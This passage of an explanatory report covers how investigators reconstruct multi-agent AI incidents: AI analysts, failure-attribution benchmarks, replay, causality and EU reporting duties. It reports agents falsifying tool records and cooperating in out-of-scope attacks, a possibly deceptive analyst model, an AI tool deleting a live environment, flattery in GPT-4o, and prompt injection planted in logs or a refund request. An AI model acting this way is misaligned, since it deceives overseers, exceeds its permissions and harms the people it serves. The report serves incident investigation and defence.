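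The researchers also could not rule out deliberate deception. Sol ran about 5% of the agents in the incident, and those agents had cooperated in activity they recognised as out of scope. The researchers worried that reading the transcripts might make an analyst more likely to side with the agents in them. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have detected one. An analyst's omission of the worst passage is harder to catch than an invented quotation, because the investigator has nothing to look up. A second analyst running on the same model may omit the passage too.

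Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Both claims seem right. The AI analysts were most useful for finding specific passages, such as the altered tool records, that a person could then check. Their counts and their reports that something never happened deserve less trust.

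### Hugging Face's choice of model

Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face said that reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, partly because thousands of failed attempts hid the successful ones. Its AI-assisted software rebuilt the timeline, decoded the attackers' files and commands, and listed the exposed credentials.

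An open-weight model can run on the victim's own machines, so logs that may contain working passwords don't have to be sent to another company. Commercial models may also refuse to analyse an attack because the material looks like hacking. Wijk and colleagues had this problem with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block such requests, until OpenAI gave them access without the classifiers. A victim can't count on getting such an exemption in time during an attack. The victim can also keep a copy of an open-weight model and rerun the analysis years later, whereas a provider may retire or change a commercial one.

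GLM 5.2 also had no known part in the attack, so Hugging Face avoided the conflict of interest that Sol posed. These facts don't make the model's reading of the records more accurate, but researchers have tested it on a task similar to an investigator's.

### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

In failure attribution, a model reads the record of a failed run and identifies the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report some of the best results so far. Using GLM 5.2, their method identified the right agent in 72.3% of 184 failures from the Who&When benchmark and the exact step in 52.7%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also claims the best step accuracy on that benchmark.

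*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of annotated failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The decisive error in each log is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Models are scored separately on naming the agent that made this error and the exact step where it occurred. Naming the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), step accuracies on the benchmark's two parts were only 25.5% and 8.8% when it appeared.

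DeFA first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and has a model choose between the candidates. In one Who&When run, the task was to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another used it to compare the rankings at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. The table was correct, but the second agent had overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*. DeFA therefore chose step 16, as the human annotators had.

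The simplest alternative is to give a model the whole log and ask it to find the error. With GLM 5.2, this method found the exact step only 17.9% of the time, but it came within three steps 68.5% of the time, compared with 71.7% for DeFA. DeFA therefore has a much smaller advantage for an investigator who will read a few steps on either side anyway than for one who needs the exact step.

The table shows how much the results depend on the kind of failure. Agents produced the natural failures on their own, while researchers created the others by inserting errors into successful runs.

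| Method | Benchmark | Kind of failure | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA with GLM 5.2 | Who&When, 184 runs | Natural | 52.7% |
| RecordRoute | CatchBench, 126 runs from Who&When | Natural | 37.5% |
| RecordRoute | TraceElephant, 218 runs | Natural | 27.1% |
| DeFA with GLM 5.2 | Who&When Pro, sample of 300 | Inserted | 80.3% |
| RecordRoute | Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs | Inserted | 90.9% |

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small program that learns from labelled examples which words and fragments of text tend to appear in faulty steps. It takes about nine milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor. On CatchBench, its top three choices included the labelled error in 77.8% of cases, so it could provide a shortlist with little computation.

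These runs are short, however, averaging about nine steps on CatchBench, 27 on TraceElephant and six on Who&When Pro, so "within three steps" can cover much of a run. None of the scores are for GPT-5.6 Sol, so they don't measure how accurate METR and Redwood's analysts were. The right answer can also be debatable. If one agent misreads a number and another fails to check it, annotators have to pick one step, and *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites research arguing that a single label is often ill-posed.

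#### Why the highest scores are the least informative

Inserted errors give researchers a definite answer to score against. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro includes an inserted error only if it turned a success into a failure. But the insertion can leave traces unrelated to the error itself.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the faulty step in 310 of the benchmark's 311 text runs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text-based games. This happened because the software that resumed each run after the fault was inserted didn't record any reasoning. Anyone could therefore score 99.7% by choosing the last step with reasoning, without reading the text. GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 57.2%.

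Xu and Gao then trained small models on the benchmark's answers. The trained models scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Three general-purpose models without this training started with lower scores, but the two tested with the added reasoning lost at most nine points.

RecordRoute's 90.9% deserves similar caution. Once trained, it scores each step separately, so it can't check whether a step contradicts an earlier one. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent software it hadn't been trained on, it found 49.0% of the errors, slightly fewer than a rule that always chose the last step (49.4%). Investigators would usually have to use it on unfamiliar software too, since few deployers have hundreds of labelled failures from the system that has just failed.

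The choice of score can also make a useless tool look effective. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that blames every agent on Aegis, a benchmark in which a conversation may have several faulty agents. On a measure that gives partial credit, the rule scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When they required exactly the right set of agents, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Finding root causes in server records

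Operators of large websites have a similar problem when a service fails. They need to find the fault that started the failure using telemetry, meaning the logs, traces and performance measurements from many machines. OpenRCA is a benchmark for this task with data from a bank, a telecoms system and an online market. According to *DataTrace* (2026), even strong models solve well under half of its cases.

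That is still a large improvement over early results. In *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko cites an early best score of 11.34%, which an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved on a test with 335 failures and more than 68 gigabytes of data. The figures match OpenRCA's. He adds that models were equally confident in their explanations whether the explanations were right or wrong.

The data is too large for a model to read directly. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) estimates that a half-hour window contains about 2 gigabytes. The benchmark's agent therefore writes programs to search the files and reads the output. It often failed to examine all the files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found. Settling early is a serious weakness when a fault spreads, because the most prominent alarm often comes from a machine that failed later.

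OpenRCA scores only the final answer, so a model can get full marks for a lucky guess. Its successor, OpenRCA 2.0, also checks the chain of causes that leads to the failure. *DataTrace* reports that many of the correct answers lacked adequate support. An unsupported answer can still help an investigator decide where to look, but it can't go into a report until someone has found the evidence.

### Text that misleads its reader

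An AI analyst may follow an instruction that appears in a log, as Copilot followed the hidden instructions in the EchoLeak email. An attacker can exploit this by getting a program to log a message addressed to the model that will later investigate. Budichenko warns that an analyst with access to other systems might then carry out the attacker's command or leak passwords. More subtly, an attacker could plant text that describes an event as an authorised test.

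This can happen without an attacker planning it. The July message board was full of requests and arguments that agents had written to persuade other agents, and the AI analysts read the same text. That may be part of why Sol accepted the board's approval as an excuse for the malicious code change.

Investigators can limit the damage by giving the analyst a read-only copy of the records, with no credentials or internet connection. They can also mark where each record begins and ends, and instruct the analyst to report any instructions it finds inside. Marking the text makes the analyst less likely to follow those instructions, but it still might, so the access restrictions matter more. They prevent a misled analyst from doing damage elsewhere, though it can still write a misleading report.

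### When two AI analysts disagree

Using two AI analysts exposes some errors, but the investigator has to decide what to do when they disagree. In a hypothetical case, analysts A and B each read the same 100 transcripts and mark the ones they think an agent altered.

| | B: altered | B: clean |
|---|---|---|
| **A: altered** | 5 | 6 |
| **A: clean** | 4 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds reassuring. But altered transcripts are rare, so two analysts could agree on most of the set without being able to recognise one. A marks 11% as altered and B marks 9%. If both had assigned those marks at random, they would still have agreed about 82% of the time:

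> 0.11 × 0.09 + 0.89 × 0.91 = 0.8198

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

> kappa = (0.90 − 0.8198) / (1 − 0.8198) ≈ 0.45

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so A and B agree only moderately. Kappa doesn't show which analyst is right, and both could be wrong about a transcript they agree on.

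#### Estimating what both missed

Between them, the analysts flagged 15 transcripts. Ecologists have a method called capture-recapture for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and it works here too. B flagged 5 of the 11 transcripts that A flagged, or about 45%. If B also finds about 45% of all altered transcripts, its 9 flags imply a total of about 20:

> 11 × 9 / 5 = 19.8

That would mean both analysts missed about five. With an overlap of only five, the estimate is very rough. A small-sample version of the formula gives 19, with a 95% range that extends to about 26.

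The formula also assumes that every flag is correct, so a person should first check the flagged transcripts against the raw records, starting with the ten on which A and B disagree. The disagreement may have a simple cause, such as one analyst counting failed attempts at alteration or receiving a shortened copy. Suppose the person finds that three of A's six separate flags and one of B's four are false alarms, and that the five shared flags are correct. Removing the four false alarms leaves each analyst with eight correct flags and lowers the estimate by about a third, to 8 × 8 / 5, or about 13, of which the analysts have found 11.

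#### Why two copies of one model are a poor check

Capture-recapture also requires the analysts to miss cases independently. If A and B run on the same model, they will probably overlook the same things. Suppose 40 transcripts are altered, 10 crudely and 30 subtly, and both analysts find all the crude ones and none of the subtle ones. They agree on every transcript, so kappa is 1, and the estimated total is 10 × 10 / 10 = 10. The investigator would conclude that the analysts had found every altered transcript, when they had missed 30.

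Capture-recapture instead overestimates the total if the analysts are good at different things. Xu and Gao's study includes a real case with a known total, the 163 failures in the main test of another benchmark, AFTraj. GPT-4.1 and a simple program that sees only the words of the current turn each found the right turn in 82 failures, but only 36 were found by both. Capture-recapture would estimate 82 × 82 / 36, or about 187 failures, which is 15% too many. The overlap was small because the program did better on inserted errors and GPT-4.1 did much better on natural ones.

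Despite this error, the pair was far more useful than two copies of GPT-4.1 would probably have been. At least one of them was right on 128 of the 163 failures. When they disagreed, an investigator would know to read the records for that failure, though not which of the two to believe.

A person should decide the disputed cases from the raw records, and leave a case undecided if the records don't settle it. Giving a third AI analyst the deciding vote doesn't solve the problem. If it runs on the same model as A, it will tend to agree with A, and the majority will mostly reflect that model's tendencies.

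### Working rules

A person should read a random sample without seeing the AI's labels, because people who know the label tend to look for reasons to agree with it. The sample needs to include transcripts that the analysts marked clean, because only those can contain cases that everyone missed. In the invented case, suppose six of the 85 transcripts marked clean had been altered. A sample of 30 would miss all six about 7% of the time, so finding none would be good evidence that there were fewer than six, but not proof that there were none. If each transcript is a million tokens long, reading one takes about 50 hours, so the person has to sample shorter passages, and the result applies only to alterations visible within a passage.

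Investigators can also plant known cases in a copy of the records and count how many the analyst finds. If it finds 12 of 20 planted alterations, it probably misses many real ones. To measure false alarms, investigators can give it transcripts that someone has already checked and found clean. The planted cases have to resemble real ones, or the analyst may detect the planting, as the models trained on ALFAgent did. They should also include difficult cases. When Wijk and colleagues tested their estimated times by hiding about 139,000 known ones, the median error was only 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered places where estimating was easy.

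At least one analyst should run on a model from a different developer, and preferably none should run on a model involved in the incident. Models from different companies may still miss the same things, because they learn from much of the same text. An ordinary text search is also useful because it fails in different ways. On AFTraj, the simple program was right on 46 failures that GPT-4.1 got wrong.

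An AI analyst should cite the transcript, the entry number and the exact words that support each claim in its report. Ordinary software can easily confirm that the words are there, which catches invented quotations. A person still has to read the surrounding entries to judge whether the quotation supports the claim. If the claim is that something never happened, there is no passage to cite, so the analyst should list the files it read and the searches it ran. The investigator can then compare that list with the full set of records. This check might have exposed the data missing from METR and Redwood's early figure much sooner.

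## Finding causes and assigning responsibility

People can accept every entry on a timeline and still disagree about the cause. OpenAI and the METR and Redwood researchers agree that on 10 July 2026, at about 09:40, an agent found Hugging Face access tokens, which it shared on the message board. If that agent had never run, one of the hundreds of others might have found the same tokens an hour later, or none might have. A claim about cause depends partly on what would have happened otherwise, which the records can't show.

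### When removing one agent changes nothing

Under the standard legal test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred but for the act. By this test, the cleanup script caused the loss of budget-old.xlsx, because the file would still exist without the script. The test fails when another agent would have done the same thing.

In a hypothetical case, agents A and B are both deleting old folders from the same list. A's delete request reaches the storage service at 14:00:01 and removes a folder that a customer still needs. B's request for the same folder arrives a second later and gets "not found". A's request fails the but-for test because B's would have deleted the folder anyway. B's request also fails because the folder was already gone. Neither request counts as a cause under the test, even though the log shows that A's removed the folder.

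Sardianos and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately spread a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that removing any one of them makes no difference. They call this attribution laundering.

#### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of cause that handles such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives its simplest version and illustrates it with two people throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. In plain words, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

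1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Without the event, the outcome would have been different, as long as some chosen set of other facts stayed as they actually were. (The set can be empty, which gives the but-for test.)
3. No smaller part of the event would meet the other conditions alone.

In the folder case, the fact to hold fixed is that B's request deleted nothing.

| Situation | Does B's request delete the folder? | Folder |
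|---|---|---|
| What happened | No | Gone |
| Without A's request | Yes | Gone |
| Without A's request, holding fixed that B's deletes nothing | No | Survives |
| Without B's request | – | Gone |

A's request counts as a cause because of the third row. In that row, B's request finds the folder and leaves it alone. This would hardly happen in practice, but removing B's request as a backup shows what A's request contributed. B's request isn't a cause, whichever facts the investigator holds fixed, because A's request always deletes the folder first.

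This answer depends on the storage service's record of the result of each request. If the service had logged only that two requests arrived, nothing would distinguish A from B. Halpern and Pearl stress in *Causes and Explanations* that a causal claim holds only relative to a model of the situation, and that two closely related models can give opposite answers. An investigator who names a cause should therefore list the facts the model includes.

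What counts as a cause also depends on which version of the definition the investigator uses. Suppose a payment service suspends an account if either of two fraud-checking agents flags it, and both do. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions let the investigator imagine that the other agent had stayed silent, which makes each flag a cause. The 2015 version allows only facts that actually held, so the two flags are a cause only together, and each is part of that cause. The choice of version also affects responsibility scores. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes two conditions for sequences of decisions and reports that the 2015 version often violated them in a simulation with the card game Goofspiel. Correcting for this changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of 50% to 112%,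 depending on the scoring method.

### Testing a cause by replay

Halpern's definition assumes that the investigator knows how each fact depends on the others. Nobody can write down these dependencies for a large AI model, but an investigator can rerun the model with one thing changed. Many published methods for automated failure attribution define the decisive error by the result of such a rerun, but then have a model estimate it from the log without rerunning anything.

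A replay is only as good as what someone saved during the original run:

| What to save | Reason |
|---|---|
| The model's full input, including tool descriptions | The model has to start from the same text |
| Model version, sampling settings and random seed | A different version or setting can change the choice |
| Every tool result | The replay can reuse the results instead of, for example, paying a real refund again |
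| Files, running programs and their position in any random sequence | Tools have to behave as they did before |

#### Why the same input can give different runs

Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always choose the likeliest token instead of picking partly at random, doesn't fully remove the variation in a hosted model's outputs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) attributes the remaining variation to rounding and to the way providers process requests in batches. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other customers' requests are in the batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one is chosen, and the agent may then act differently.

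Shah observed exact replays when a model ran on a local machine with a fixed seed and handled one request at a time. But the provider of a hosted model may change the version without notice. Sardianos and colleagues accept that this may make reliable replay impossible, and recommend making no causal claim when it does.

The surrounding software can also make a replay differ from the original run. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this without an AI model, by running a fixed sequence of actions from 24 saved states of a benchmark whose tools fail at random. The restored copies had the same data and random seed as the originals, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots didn't record how far the program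 had got in its sequence of random numbers, so a tool that had failed in the original run could succeed in the copy. When that position was also restored, all 24 copies matched.

The copies agreed with one another in every state, even when they differed from the original. An investigator who ran five replays and found them identical could wrongly conclude that they were faithful. The final result was also the same in every run, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the differences. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences would change the behaviour of an agent that runs on a model. They recommend that anyone who uses replays to identify a cause first report how often unedited replays match the original run.

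#### How many replays are enough

In the refund case, an investigator can replay the episode with and without the customer's second complaint to test whether the complaint led to the refund request. The results below are invented.

| Version | Runs with a refund request | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70 to 97% |
| Second complaint removed | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15 to 52% |

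The difference is 60 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 30 to 77. This is good evidence that the second complaint made a refund more likely and that the agent sometimes requests one without it. If the true rates are 90% and 30%, an investigator who ran each version only once would get the same outcome from both about a third of the time, and might conclude the complaint had no effect.

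Some changes also create situations that could never have occurred. Suppose an agent deleted a file by mistake and later failed at its task. If the investigator removes the mistake from the agent's history but leaves the file missing, the replay tests how the agent handles an unexplained loss. To measure the mistake's full effect, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend restarting from before it or changing the history and the files together. If the agent then takes an action it never took originally, no saved tool result exists for it, so the investigator has to simulate the tool and make another assumption about how it would have behaved.

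### Published replay systems

Shah's program, also called Causal Agent Replay, looks for the step that caused a failure. In one of his examples, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call issues the refund, but it results from the decision one step earlier.

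For each step, the program keeps everything before it as recorded, has the same model make the choice again, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this many times and estimates how much the chance of failure falls. Redoing a harmless early step, such as the lookup, also gives the model another chance at every later decision, so early steps look influential even when they aren't. Shah therefore selects the latest step where a new choice still makes a difference beyond chance. This rule finds the last point where the run could have gone differently, which may not be where the fault lies. To test the hidden instruction itself, an investigator has to remove it from the agent's input, which the program can also do.

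Redoing steps one at a time gives misleading totals when two steps cause a failure only in combination. Shah tested this on an artificial system that fails only if two steps both go wrong. His figures imply that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the program redoes it. The system then fails 100% of the time with both bad choices kept, 30% with one kept and the other redone, and 9% with both redone. Together, the two bad choices raise the chance of failure by 91 percentage points. But redoing either one alone lowers it by 70 points, and the two effects add up to 140.

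The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, avoids this double counting. It averages a step's contribution over every order in which someone could add the steps:

> Added first: 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21
> Added second: 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70
> Average: 0.455

In one test, the correct answer was two equal shares of 0.455, for a total of 0.91. Causal Agent Replay estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with close to zero for an irrelevant third step and a total of 0.909. In a separate test with three steps, it also found the one that mattered. These results show that the calculation works when the answer is known in advance, but Shah hasn't validated the program on real failures, and it doesn't handle tools with real side effects.

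Other methods replace the agent's choice with a better one. *CausalFlow* (2026) has a model propose several small corrections to a step, then reruns everything after it. If any correction turns the failure into a success, the step gets a responsibility score of 1. This score shows that the failure could have been avoided at that step, which is useful for repairs but is weaker evidence of fault. A step where a mistake made elsewhere could have been caught also scores 1, and more steps will score 1 as the model proposes more corrections. For groups of agents, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, which keeps the conversation up to a decision fixed and tries alternative messages from one agent.

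Pakhomov and Nijkamp also summarise experiments in which changing an agent's circumstances had large effects. In ChainSWE, a benchmark where coding agents fix a series of bugs, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each time from correct code, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier fixes. In another experiment, researchers presented a wrong claim from a model's own thoughts, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when it appeared in their own thoughts. An investigator who edits a record for a replay therefore has to preserve the apparent source of each passage.

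None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined comes with a measurement of how often unedited replays match the original. Until such measurements are available, the methods' results are better for choosing what to investigate than for naming a cause in a final report.

### HANSARD's measure of joint effect

Replay can also show whether a harm came from individual agents or from the group. HANSARD, the architecture whose recorders sit outside the agents' reach, includes a measure for this:

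> ρ = (v(all) − sum of v(each)) / v(all)

Here v is how much the probability of harm falls when the investigator removes an agent, or all of them, and lets any remaining agents react. If the harm was certain and removing an agent makes it impossible, v is 1 for that agent. If another agent steps in and does the same thing, v is 0. The four groups below are invented.

| Group of three agents | v(all) | v(each) | ρ |
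|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable: one deletes the folder, but either of the others would have | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | (1 − 0) / 1 = 1 |
| In series: one selects the folder, one approves, one deletes | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | (1 − 3) / 1 = −2 |
| One does everything, and the others are irrelevant | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | (1 − 1) / 1 = 0 |
| One obtains the password, and either of the others can use it | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | (1 − 1) / 1 = 0 |

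Each agent's Shapley value would be a third of the harm in both of the first two rows. ρ differs between those rows, which is why Sardianos and colleagues report the two measures together. When attribution laundering spreads an act across agents, each agent's own effect falls towards zero and ρ rises towards 1, which makes the spreading visible.

However, ρ doesn't identify who acted. For that, HANSARD uses Halpern's 2015 definition and counts how many other agents' inaction the investigator has to hold fixed. In the first row, the agent that deleted the folder is a cause, and the count is two. The search stops at a limit set in advance, so an agent it doesn't identify as a cause may still be one.

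Sardianos and colleagues also warn against treating 1 − ρ as the share of harm that individuals caused. For the agents in series, that share would be 300%. A high ρ also doesn't show that anyone meant to hide, because companies often run spare copies of an agent in case one fails. The last two rows of the table have the same ρ although the groups work differently. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has studied how the measure behaves in mixed groups. ρ also depends on what counts as one agent. If an investigator treats the three interchangeable agents as a single agent, ρ drops from 1 to 0.

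Large groups would be hard to measure. Testing each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack, with 50 replays per test, would take 35,100 replays of the whole incident, including those of the unchanged version and the version with every agent removed. Errors would also add up, because the formula compares each agent's removal with the same unchanged replays. If v(all) is about 1 and the estimated probability of harm in the unchanged replays is off by one percentage point, ρ is off by about 7. Grouping agents by role would help, but the choice of groups would affect the result.

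HANSARD does not test ρ against incidents with known causes, and it calls the question of when a replay is valid the largest gap in its proposal. For now, ρ is most useful for describing how a small group's actions combined.

### From causes to people and organisations

After finding that an agent's choice caused harm, investigators still need to learn why the agent made that choice and who could have prevented the harm. Ezell and colleagues look for three types of factor. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from a particular use, such as an ambiguous task, excessive access to tools or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures in the agent's observation, understanding, decisions or actions. These errors lead most directly to the harm, but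 they arise from system and contextual factors.

For example, an agent may send private data to a stranger after reading a malicious web page. The cognitive error is that it followed the page's instructions. The page is a contextual factor, and the software that failed to filter it is a system factor. Different people can act on these factors. A developer can improve the filter, and a deployer can block the site.

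Factors can also combine to cause an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company wrote that its changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. Ezell and colleagues accept that some factors fit more than one type, and suggest choosing the type that points to a useful correction. This is sensible for preventing the next incident, but it lets a company choose the type that makes its product look best.

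#### The dispute over Kiro

Both accounts of the December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) mention access permissions, but they classify the event differently. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers didn't need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires. Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that the problem was access control, not AI autonomy.

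The two sides contradict each other less than the headlines suggest:

- **The deletion.** TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's public statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment.
- **The scale.** Amazon gave no duration for the interruption, and said it affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. A minor service can be down for the 13 hours that the newspaper's sources described.
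- **A second outage.** Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere within Amazon. The dispute is therefore about where it happened, not whether it did.

The types of factor that Ezell and colleagues use show how the same events can support both labels.

| Reported fact | Type of factor | Source | Who could have changed it |
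|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Cognitive | Financial Times' sources | Kiro's developers |
| Kiro had access that allowed the deletion | Contextual | Both sides describe broad permissions | Whoever managed access |
| Kiro asks before acting by default, but users configure what it can do | System | Amazon | Kiro's developers and the engineer |
| Nobody else had to approve the change | No clear fit | Financial Times; Amazon later made peer review mandatory | AWS managers |

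If the newspaper's sources are right, either a different choice by Kiro or narrower permissions would probably have prevented the outage, so Kiro's choice and the broad permissions would both be but-for causes. The last row fits neither "AI error" nor "user error" well, because a missing review is a management decision rather than a mistake by an engineer or a tool.

Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual action. This is true of the permissions, which were dangerous whoever held them, but an engineer with the same permissions might not have deleted the environment. To test that, Amazon could give Kiro the original task many times and compare how often it chose deletion with what experienced engineers chose. The run's transcript and settings should also show whether the engineer approved the deletion, had told Kiro not to ask for approval,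 or was never asked. "User error" would describe the first two cases much better than the third.

The Decoder considers the new review requirement hard to reconcile with Amazon's explanation. The requirement is weak evidence for either side, because a second reviewer can stop a bad change from a person or an AI tool. It does show that Amazon thought a safeguard was missing. Amazon makes Kiro and runs AWS, so it is responsible whether the error is attributed to a person or to the tool. The attribution has more effect on Kiro's reputation with potential customers.

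The same kind of disagreement arose over outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. Amazon said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, but also that the cause was "unrelated to AI". It blamed systems that let the engineer's error spread too widely. Weak safeguards may well explain the size of the outage, but the AI tool's advice was part of how it began. Whether the tool made a difference depends on what the engineer would have done after reading the old wiki directly, which Amazon's statement doesn't address.

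### Formal measures and human judgments

A serious objection to scoring responsibility is that people don't assign it that way. Sardianos and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Saxena and others that compared formal measures with people's judgments and found that none consistently matched. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) concludes from experiments that people differ about causes even when they agree on how the events depend on one another.

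People's judgments of blame also depend on facts that the formulas leave out. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which either a human instructed an AI system to hack bank accounts, or the AI instructed the human to. When the AI had little agency, participants blamed the human more in either role. When it had medium agency, they put more blame on whichever did the hacking. A measure based only on whose removal would prevent the harm would not capture these differences.

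The formulas can differ from people's judgments without being wrong, since they may measure something narrower and people's judgments can be inconsistent or biased. There is also no agreed standard among the formulas. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares several ways to divide blame and finds no single best one, because each lacks some property that people might want. A report that an agent was "40% responsible" therefore depends partly on which formula the investigator chose.

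Formal measures are still useful for testing claims about what would have prevented the harm. If a company argues that no single agent made a difference, a high ρ can show that removing the whole group would have made a difference. Someone who disputes the result can rerun the replays or change an assumption, which isn't possible with an investigator's intuition.

Sardianos and colleagues keep causes, responsibility and accountability separate. HANSARD would trace accountability from agents to the people and organisations they acted for, taking into account who could have foreseen the harm and who could have intervened. Legal liability is a separate question and depends on the jurisdiction. In the Kiro case, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If AWS's records contain an earlier warning or a similar near miss, that would matter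 more for judging the managers' responsibility than any score calculated from Kiro's run.

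## Reporting to regulators, outside investigators and courts

An investigator's findings usually go to people who have never seen the records. A regulator may want a short notice within days, an outside investigator wants access to the data, and a court wants evidence that each record is genuine. None of them needs the records to agree, but most of the rules were written on the assumption that one company would hold all the records.

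### Logging and reporting in the EU

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty. Each company is responsible only for the logs under its control.

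Pustozerova and colleagues point out that these articles don't prescribe fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. A provider could therefore comply while keeping a log that omits much of what an investigator needs. They also warn that six months may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually, because the earliest entries can expire before anyone notices the attack.

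ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, is meant to supply more detail. National standards bodies received a draft for a vote in 2025. Even a finished standard would be voluntary. Following it would create a legal presumption of compliance with Article 12 only if Europe's standards bodies adopted it and the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that plans to rely on the standard should check whether both have happened.

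Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must notify the national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

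These rules work reasonably well with conflicting records. A provider must report once a link is reasonably likely, even if the conflict is unresolved, but it may send an incomplete report first and a full one later. The full report can differ greatly from the first. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July 2026, so a 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August. By then the METR and Redwood researchers had seen only about 285 transcripts and didn't know that agents had falsified tool records. In a report filed that day, OpenAI would probably have treated those records as sound.

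Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authority before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. Editing a live agent's standing instructions to see whether the fault disappears could break this rule, but testing the change on a copy probably wouldn't. The rule applies to the provider's investigation, so it doesn't stop a customer or a storage company from deleting its own logs. It also doesn't clearly cover emergency measures to contain an attack.

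#### When the duties begin

According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk requirements in Chapter III, including logging. Those requirements now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. For at least 16 months, a provider may have to report an incident without being required to keep the logs that would explain it. The reporting duty may also have little effect during that time, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III too.

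#### The code for general-purpose models

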